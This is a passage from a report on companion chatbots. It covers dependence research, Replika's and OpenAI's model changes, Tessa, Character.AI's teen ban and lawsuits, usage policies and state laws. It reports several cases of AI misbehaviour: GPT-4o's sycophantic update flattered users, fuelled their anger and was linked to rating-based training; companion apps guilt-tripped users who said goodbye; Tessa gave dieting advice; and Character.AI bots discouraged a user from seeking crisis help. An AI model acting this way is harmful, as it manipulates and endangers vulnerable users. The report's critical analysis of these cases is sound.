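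*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of older adults in Guangzhou, China, found by contrast that those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not. The difference was larger among people with weaker human ties. Among people who used AI for company, however, those more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. Both surveys compare people at one point in time, and neither used a random sample. They also measured different things, and a person can feel less lonely without being happier overall. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely, and calls the question urgent.

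*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses accounts of companion chatbot use that are relevant to teenagers. It describes how emotional support can become attachment, which can then displace other relationships and harm well-being and schoolwork. These accounts help explain what dependence is like, but they cannot be used to estimate how many teenagers experience it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. It treats vulnerability, attachment and dependence as conditions that make a chatbot more likely to distort someone's beliefs or take over their decisions. Some users, for example, kept returning for fully worded romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges. Fewer than one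 conversation in a thousand showed potential for severe distortion, but the rate was higher when people discussed relationships or their health.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could therefore miss the problem, or make it worse by training the model to get higher ratings.

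How often people use a chatbot may be a better warning sign of dependence than how long each session lasts. In Milton and colleagues' survey, young adults who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups. Few of these people used chatbots for companionship, so the finding may not apply to emotional dependence. If it does, a reminder to take a break after a long session would not reach someone who uses a chatbot 30 times a day for two minutes at a time.

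### Users who benefit without becoming dependent

People can quickly become attached to AI without obvious harm. In the five-week *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, researchers encouraged 89 people to use AI for social and emotional purposes. Their perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points, and they became more comfortable asking it for personal help and using it to manage stress. Milton and colleagues, summarising the study, note that participants largely maintained their relationships with other people. Five weeks is too short to rule out later harm.

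In Liu and colleagues' 2025 survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity, so many regular users are not looking for a substitute for people. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else. By that reasoning, limiting chatbot companionship for everyone would most hurt people like the isolated older adults in Guangzhou, who may have had the most to gain.

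## Replika, GPT-4o and the loss of a chatbot companion

Any restriction on companion chatbots also affects people who already have one, as changes made by two companies have shown. In February 2023 Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play, and in August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users valued for its warmth. Both times, some users grieved as if they had lost a friend or partner, and the company partly reversed its decision.

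### Replika's change of February 2023

Paying Replika users could flirt and act out sexual scenes with their chatbots, and roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with theirs. In early February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decision to an order from Italy's data protection authority, which cited reports that minors could access sexual content.

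The company did not warn its users. Chatbots that had returned their advances now answered "let's change the subject". *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the reaction on Replika's Reddit forum, which had 60,000 members. Users said their companions had been "lobotomized", and some reported suicidal thoughts. The forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let anyone who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version.

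De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the change, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and negative posts from 23 to 141. There was no similar shift towards negative posts in the same period of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Posts that mentioned a mental health concern, with phrases such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 before the change (0.13% of the total) to 63 after it (0.65%).

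Distressed people suddenly had a reason to post, so this fivefold rise does not mean that five times as many users were unwell. The researchers acknowledge that the posts alone cannot prove what caused the distress. But they read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad, and in 60 of them the writer linked the sadness to changes in Replika. Some users were simply angry customers. The word "refund" appeared in 321 posts after the change, compared with 3 before.

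The same researchers surveyed 101 Replika users, who on average felt closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In another survey, 120 users expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app, car or game character, but less than a pet. Respondents to both surveys came from online Replika communities, so they were probably among its most devoted users.

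### GPT-4o's sycophancy, replacement and retirement

Before replacing GPT-4o, OpenAI released an update in late April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says several changes probably combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

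OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no transition period. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model and later listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among its improvements over GPT-4o. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

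Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, upvoted 10,000 times, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to bring the model back for subscribers. He also promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again, and admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

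On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that newer models now had better personalities that users could adjust, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o could have been several hundred thousand people, because ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, most of the people counted could not have chosen GPT-4o, because only subscribers had access to it.

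OpenAI said business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individuals. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* reports that some users felt OpenAI had broken a promise. They also noticed that the model would disappear the day before Valentine's Day, and one developer had posted a joke invitation to its funeral.

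### What GPT-4o's users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from the week of GPT-5's launch. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another wished for a chance to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning".

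Lai also found that users who complained about losing their choice of model were more likely to argue in terms of rights, but not clearly more likely to express grief. About half of the posts with words such as "forced" made an argument about rights, compared with 15% of those that said little or nothing about choice. Only 31 posts used such words, so the result is tentative. It suggests that the way a company removes a model can provoke protest, in addition to the grief caused by the loss itself.

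Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement. Very few posts were mainly about finding an alternative. Wu has not finished checking how reliably the language model sorted the posts, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

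Both studies cover people who protested in public, and a small number of them wrote much of the material. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Neither study measured mental health, so neither can show how many users grieved or for how long. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune (2026) that people who were otherwise well might cope easily, while some who had relied on GPT-4o for support could grieve as they would for a friend.

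Users often complained that the newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, some users may have missed a familiar character more than a kinder one. The replacement could then feel like a loss even if it was better by most measures.

An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues supports this idea. They asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion, on a scale up to 100. The average rating was 14 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion became better at understanding language and emotion, and 40 if it could also talk to thousands of other people and love hundreds of them.

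Users can be loyal to a model even if it isn't good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead people to campaign against its removal. OpenAI's test users had also liked the sycophantic update.

### How attachment may form

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that many people become attached to a chatbot without looking for a companion. They compare this to the way a friendship forms at work. For example, someone asks a chatbot to help with a tense email and mentions being furious with a colleague. The chatbot replies sympathetically, and the next day the person tells it something more personal.

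Shi and colleagues describe several features of chatbots that encourage this. A chatbot is available late at night or straight after an argument, when friends may be asleep or busy. Confiding in it carries little risk of embarrassment or of burdening anyone. Its replies are often warmer than expected, so people begin to think of it as somewhere to take their troubles. If it remembers earlier conversations, they don't have to explain everything again, and if it is sycophantic, it usually takes their side. Friends can then seem unreliable by comparison, and people confide in them less.

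The evidence for these steps varies.

| Step | Evidence | Is it experimental? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Most people in KFF's poll who had asked AI about their health gave speed as a major reason | No, a survey of motives |
| Disclosure met with warmth | In the trials that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, a moderate setting produced the most attachment | Yes, for the chatbot's behaviour |
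| Memory of past talks | Some of Chen and colleagues' interviewees grieved when a chatbot lost their shared history | No, interviews |
| Sycophancy | The users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update seemed to like it | Partly: a company test of liking, not attachment |
| Growing preference for the chatbot | People assigned to personal conversations became more willing to confide in AI | Yes, for stated preferences |

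In the four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI, researchers asked participants at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for AI rose by 11.6% and preference for humans fell by 10.3%. Those who could talk about anything shifted in the same direction, while those assigned impersonal topics hardly changed.

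The conversations probably caused the difference, although many participants dropped out of the experiment, which weakens that conclusion. Someone who says they would rather confide in an AI may still call a friend. The topics had no significant effect on emotional dependence, so people may become more willing to confide in a chatbot without coming to need it.

Many people probably take longer than four weeks to become attached. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 Replika users by Marita Skjuve and colleagues, in which relationships generally developed gradually and varied widely from person to person.

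### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some companion chatbots respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or appealing to them to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to these goodbyes were manipulative.

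The rate of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if left alone, or pressed the user to answer a question. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot wrote as though it could physically stop the user from leaving.

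These results do not prove that the companies wrote such replies deliberately. A language model playing a devoted partner may produce them because fictional lovers often talk this way. But the sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for well-being, gave no manipulative replies, so companies can apparently avoid them.

To test whether the replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could stay for up to ten more minutes. After the neutral farewell, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. With the other four replies, they stayed for an average of 42 to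 63 seconds.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were still polite to the chatbot. In a second experiment, promising one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

Part of the measured effect comes from the comparison with a neutral goodbye, which gives the user nothing to answer. A promise of one more thing invites the question "What is it?" The experiments measured only how long people stayed after one goodbye from a chatbot they had just started using. They do not show whether such replies bring people back the next day, or how guilt would affect someone who had loved a chatbot for a year.

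Companies may have little reason to give up the most effective tactic, which is to promise the user one more thing. In another experiment, people who read a needy or coercive reply were more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral one, but the promise did not have that effect. A law against manipulative goodbyes would therefore have to cover appeals to curiosity as well as to guilt.

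### Withdrawing a companion with less harm

Banning a companion chatbot to protect emotionally dependent users is likely to hurt some of them at first. Users can also be hurt when the company behind a chatbot fails. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Illinois's ban on AI therapy took effect as soon as it became law, so people using a banned product had no time to find other help.

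Users' distress is a reason to plan a chatbot's withdrawal carefully, but it does not settle whether the chatbot should stay available. Adam Raine used GPT-4o, and if his parents' account is correct, keeping the model available to spare users who were attached to it also left other suicidal teenagers at risk. Nobody has reliable figures for either harm.

Companies can avoid much of the problem by acting before people become attached. OpenAI began withdrawing the April 2025 update after three days, when few people could have built a relationship with that version. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it.

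A company can also stop offering a feature to new users while existing ones keep it, roughly as Replika did in its partial restoration of March 2023. This approach spares people who are already attached and prevents new attachments, but it is unsuitable if existing users include children or people in danger.

De Freitas and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update to their companion. When the update made it cold, users' expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if they could return to the old version. When the update changed nothing, the option to return raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. People might react differently to a real loss.

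Many #keep4o users wanted proper notice and time to adjust. Wu compares this with good practice in software, where a company warns developers that it will remove a function, suggests a replacement, and only later switches the function off. Wu recommends that AI companies disclose major changes, arrange a reasonable transition, and preserve old models or provide another way to use them.

It is unclear how much it helps to warn users before retiring a chatbot. Posts using #keep4o peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, which OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier, rather than in August 2025, when it gave no warning. The notice may have given people time to organise, and their success in August had given them a reason to try again. The notice may also have let some of them save their conversations and say goodbye, which a count of posts would not show.

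Lai proposes archives of old conversations, optional access to older models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. An archive is probably the least risky. Moving a companion to a new model may ease the loss, but it also prolongs any dependence, and it would not satisfy everyone. When Soulmate closed, some users recreated their companions on other services, while others felt theirs had died. Many #keep4o users believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o.

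Another approach is to weaken attachment while keeping the chatbot available. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit how much a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next, and want chatbots to encourage people to share their worries with friends, family or a professional. A memory limit might slow new attachments, but it could also cause grief if a company imposed it suddenly on existing users.

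Sometimes a company will have to act at once, for example if a chatbot is encouraging suicide. The company can still tell users what has changed, why, and whether the change is permanent, and direct them to human support. In February 2023 Replika's users did not know why their companions had changed or how long it would last, and the hotline links came from volunteer moderators.

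## Tessa and Character.AI, two services restricted by their providers

Replika and OpenAI partly reversed their decisions when users protested, but two other providers kept restrictions that no law had required. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa because it had given dieting advice. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from talking freely to its characters.

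### NEDA's helpline and its replacement

NEDA had run a helpline for more than 20 years. On 31 March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the volunteers by email that the charity would move to "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA told NPR that volunteers were hearing from more people in crisis, which exposed the charity to legal liability. The helpline's few paid staff had just voted to unionise and suspected the move was retaliation.

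Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, it mentioned healthy eating habits. She asked for details, and it told her how much weight she could lose each week and how far to cut her calories. A doctor might give an overweight patient the same advice, but focusing on weight loss can worsen an eating disorder. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and the charity took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later, on 30 May. The plan to replace the helpline had been public for less than a week (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*).

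Thompson later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa had been separate decisions, and that NEDA never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. Her email to the volunteers had given a different impression. Tens of thousands of people had used the helpline each year. With both the helpline and the chatbot gone, NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of other resources.

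### How a scripted chatbot came to give dieting advice

The version of Tessa that researchers tested could not have written Maxwell a diet plan, because people had written all its replies in advance. It led users through eight conversations on subjects such as body image, exercise and bingeing. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, told Michigan Public that they had avoided generated replies because artificial intelligence was not ready for people at risk of eating disorders.

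Reasonable evidence supported this version. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a randomised trial that compared Tessa with a wait list in 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Tessa slightly reduced concerns about weight and shape at three months (*d* = 0.20) and six months (*d* = 0.19), but did not improve depression or anxiety. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder at six months were 2.13 times as high with Tessa, so if 80% of the wait-list group had remained free of one, for example, roughly 90% of Tessa's users would have.

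Researchers designed Tessa to prevent eating disorders in people who did not have one. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team screened out women who already seemed to have a disorder and told them how to reach NEDA's helpline. Even if nobody had altered Tessa, the trial would not have been evidence that it could replace that helpline.

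The scripted version also made mistakes, mainly when users wrote something unexpected. One woman, asked what made her feel good about herself, replied that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. Chan and colleagues, who included Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team, read users' conversations every month and replaced many of the cheerful replies with neutral ones. They read 52,129 comments from 2,409 people in at most 60 hours, and by the last few months they were finding only minor errors.

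A company called X2AI, later renamed Cass, ran the software. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public that a "systems upgrade" by Cass in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature. The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could compose replies that no psychologist had seen. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would have refused it.

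In October 2022, NEDA had passed on a complaint that Tessa was urging a user to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws said that reply came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also described an incident in early 2023 that involved the generative feature, and said NEDA had reported it to Cass. Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws's account is right, someone at NEDA had seen an unsuitable generated answer months before Maxwell did.

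*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because an algorithm classified each user's comment as positive or negative before choosing a reply. That is fair, but choosing the wrong sentence from a list is a more limited failure than making up a wrong one. Once Cass added the generative feature, the trial and the months of reviewing were little help in predicting what Tessa might write. A contract clause forbidding changes without NEDA's written consent might have prevented the problem more cheaply than any technical safeguard.

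Scripted chatbots for eating disorders have continued elsewhere. Organisations in Australia and Canada have offered one, JEM, to the public (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026, *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*).

### Sewell Setzer and his mother's lawsuit

Character.AI's chatbots, most of them created by users, generated all their replies. The company accepted users from the age of 13. One was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots, mainly one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, minutes after exchanging messages with that chatbot.

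His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. She claimed that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused her son's breakdown and death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to start the company and later returned.

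In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let a product liability claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead, along with claims against Google. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protects chatbots' words much as it protects films and video games. Conway responded that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, but she left the free-speech defence open.

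A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Families had brought those cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasts the settlements with the situation of social media companies that were about to go to trial over harm to children. The families avoided years of litigation, but no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's order.

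### Why Character.AI shut out minors

On 29 October 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day, lowering the limit as the date approached (Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The change affected about a tenth of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

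The company cited questions from regulators and news reports about what teenagers might encounter. It also said open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". If long conversations with an attentive character are themselves a risk, perhaps because teenagers come to depend on them, then removing sexual or violent replies is not enough. The company had little direct evidence of this risk to teenagers, since the main experiments on dependence studied adults.

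Futurism noted that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits. In a Mashable interview republished by CCStartup, chief executive Karandeep Anand denied that he was responding to specific safety concerns. He called the decision "the right thing to do" while the long-term effects were unknown, and pointed to OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable.

Character.AI had faced specific concerns for at least a year. Soon after Garcia sued, Harrison Dupré and her colleagues found many chatbots on the service devoted to suicide. Some claimed expertise in preventing it but drew users into role-play that romanticised it. One responded as if offended when a reporter said she wanted human help, and discouraged her from contacting a hotline.

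### Age checks, Stories and the response of teenagers

To enforce the limit, Character.AI's software estimates users' ages from their behaviour on the service and immediately moves anyone it predicts is under 18 to the restricted version. Adults moved by mistake can regain access by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company, or an identity document if the selfie is inconclusive (PiunikaWeb). Most adults should never have to prove their age, but the limit depends heavily on the software's initial estimate. With 2 million minors and 18 million adults, software that missed 10% of the minors and misjudged 5% of the adults would leave 200,000 minors chatting and require 900,000 adults to verify their age to regain access. The real error rates may be quite different.

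The checks began in the United States and spread gradually. In November 2025, users in Brazil, New Zealand and Canada said they had seen no change (PiunikaWeb, 2025). In August 2026, the Welsh government still told parents in its online safety guide, Hwb, that there was no age verification and that children could easily enter a false date of birth. The guide may be out of date, or the behavioural check may be invisible to most users.

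The company offered teenagers Stories in place of chat. Stories is interactive fiction in which users pick characters and choose how the plot develops. Teenagers could also keep using other features, such as a feed of content made with the characters (TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*). A story with set choices gives a lonely teenager much less room to confide in a character, which was presumably the company's aim. It may also be a poor substitute for teenagers who wanted someone to talk to.

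Very little is known about how teenagers responded. A TechCrunch article, *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*, describes mixed reactions in a few Reddit comments, which may not all have come from teenagers. Some commenters were disappointed but thought the ban was right, and one hoped it would finally end an addiction. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the company had not dealt with the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. Character.AI gave four weeks' notice and gradually reduced the daily limit, which was more than Replika's users got in 2023, but nobody seems to have measured whether these steps helped.

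Adults may soon lose their characters too, because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and said it would shut down the platform if it could not find a suitable buyer (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)). In court papers quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and "regulatory engagement". By late November a bidder had offered $10 million for a package including the app and users' chat histories, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The bidder wanted the histories without asking users for consent again, although a therapist closing a practice could not sell patients' confidences on those terms.

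### What the largest providers forbid

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the usage policy Meta issued in 2025 with Llama 4, a model that developers can download. None of the four bans using the models for companionship.

| Company | Therapy and licensed advice | Nearest rule on companionship |
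|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nobody may build or offer a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Nobody may imply that the AI has credentials. | No manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities; no sexual or violent role-play involving minors |
| Anthropic | A qualified person must review any assessment, diagnosis or treatment of a mental health condition before it reaches someone who might rely on it. That person must be told that AI was used. | No erotic chats; consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
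| Google | No deceptive claims of expertise in health; no automated decisions that harm people's rights in healthcare without human supervision | No sexually explicit content |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No unlicensed practice of a profession, including health professions | No sexual solicitation |

Anthropic's rule is the strictest for a company that wants to build a therapy app. A clinician would have to approve each piece of treatment advice before the user received it, so a live conversation would hardly be possible. Therabot's staff apparently read its messages after users had received them, which would be too late. But Anthropic exempts general information and wellness content, including education about stress and sleep, so a developer would not need a clinician to offer much of what a wellness app does, as under the FDA's approach.

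OpenAI's policy leaves more open to interpretation, because whether advice "requires a license" depends on local law and the policy does not define appropriate involvement. A psychologist might need to read every reply or only help design the app. Google mainly prohibits deception, so an honest chatbot that never claimed to be a clinician would probably comply. Its stricter policy for specialised health models bars unlicensed practice (Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*).

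These rules mostly bind developers and cover little of what happens when someone opens ChatGPT and describes a panic attack. OpenAI's October 2025 wording prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", and many users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. It continued to answer them, as Tom's Guide explained in *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. The current wording is clearer because it refers to tools that advise "others", which makes it plainer that people may ask on their own behalf. Google tells users in its terms not to rely on its services for medical advice (Google), which makes users responsible but does not stop Gemini from replying.

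How the assistant responds depends on its training and judgement. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has included an instruction to support users' ties with other people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Testing is needed to establish whether a model follows such instructions after 500 messages.

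A company's internal guidelines can also be worse than its public policy. In 2025 Reuters obtained Meta documents that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Nolan that the examples were inaccurate and had been removed. Meta then announced controls for parents to block its AI characters, and in January 2026 said it would suspend teenagers' access to them while it prepared a new version.

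Anthropic allows only adults to use its own app, Claude. It disables accounts that seem to belong to minors, but the owners can appeal by proving their age through a company called Yoti (Anthropic). OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT but tries to place them all in a stricter version automatically (Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). An adult placed there by mistake can verify their age through Persona, which Character.AI also uses.

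### Why the providers acted

NEDA's motive is the easiest to identify. It acted within a day when faced with screenshots of harmful advice and a public scandal, but it had tolerated earlier complaints that stayed private. This suggests that NEDA was concerned about embarrassment as well as harm.

The timing of Character.AI's decision suggests legal and political pressure. The company kept open-ended chat for minors for a year after Garcia sued. By the time it acted, more families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven chatbot companies, and two senators had just announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Anand may still have believed the decision was right. The company went further than its competitors and gave up about 2 million users, which was more than it needed to do for appearances.

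Liability explains the clauses on licensed advice better than concern about dependence does. Lawyers at Baker Donelson read OpenAI's 2025 revision as an attempt to limit its liability for what the model writes, since the revision had not changed how the model worked. A company worried mainly about dependence would have written rules on companionship, and the four policies have almost none.

A restriction that a company adopts out of self-interest can still protect people, but the company can drop it when the pressure eases or a new owner takes over. In *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation uses Character.AI's history to argue for legal duties instead of voluntary commitments.

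### Where restricted users go

A provider can restrict only its own service, and the users it turns away may find a less careful one. RoboRhythms' *Character AI ID Verification. Here Is What Really Happens to Your Data*, a blog post for people unhappy with the age checks, recommends a rival companion app with the words "No government ID required". The post is effectively an advertisement, and is evidence that someone hopes to profit from users switching, but it doesn't show that many have switched.

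Teenagers who left Character.AI could have gone to an app like that, to ChatGPT, to their friends, or back to Character.AI with a false age. Some of these options are much riskier than others. ChatGPT's version for teenagers has flaws, but it can alert a linked parent, while an app that asks for no proof of age may offer a 14-year-old sexual role-play. Researchers could find out where teenagers go by surveying the same group before and after a service closes to them. The month of notice that Character.AI gave would have been a good opportunity to do the first survey.

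In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans and age verification, arguing that they failed for social media and cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls would help least when a teenager hides the conversations, as Adam Raine did. A restriction on every service would leave teenagers fewer alternatives, but it would need the age checks she opposes, and the apps that worry parents most would probably be the most willing to ignore it.

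## Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

State laws apply to every company that offers a chatbot to a state's residents, including the less careful ones. The companion chatbot laws that New York and California passed in 2025 mainly required disclosure and crisis protocols. In 2026 both states passed stricter laws on how a chatbot may behave towards people under 18. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of California's takes effect on 1 July 2027.

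### The laws of 2025

New York's 2025 law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, covers systems designed to simulate a lasting humanlike relationship. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. A chatbot must do all three to be covered, and the law excludes those that their makers mainly design and market for research, technical help or efficiency.

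New York requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires this notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The law imposes no extra duties towards minors. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025), the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* notes that the law does not expressly allow users to sue.

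California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do rather than what its maker designed it for. According to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the law covers systems that give humanlike replies and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, some video game characters, and simple voice-activated speakers.

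In California, an operator must disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always make this disclosure. It must also remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly encouraging sexual activity. Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

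Some child safety groups thought these protections were weak because they depend on a company knowing that a user is a minor, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*. A company that never asks users their age can say it did not know. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening will also never see the break reminder.

### Why Newsom vetoed AB 1064

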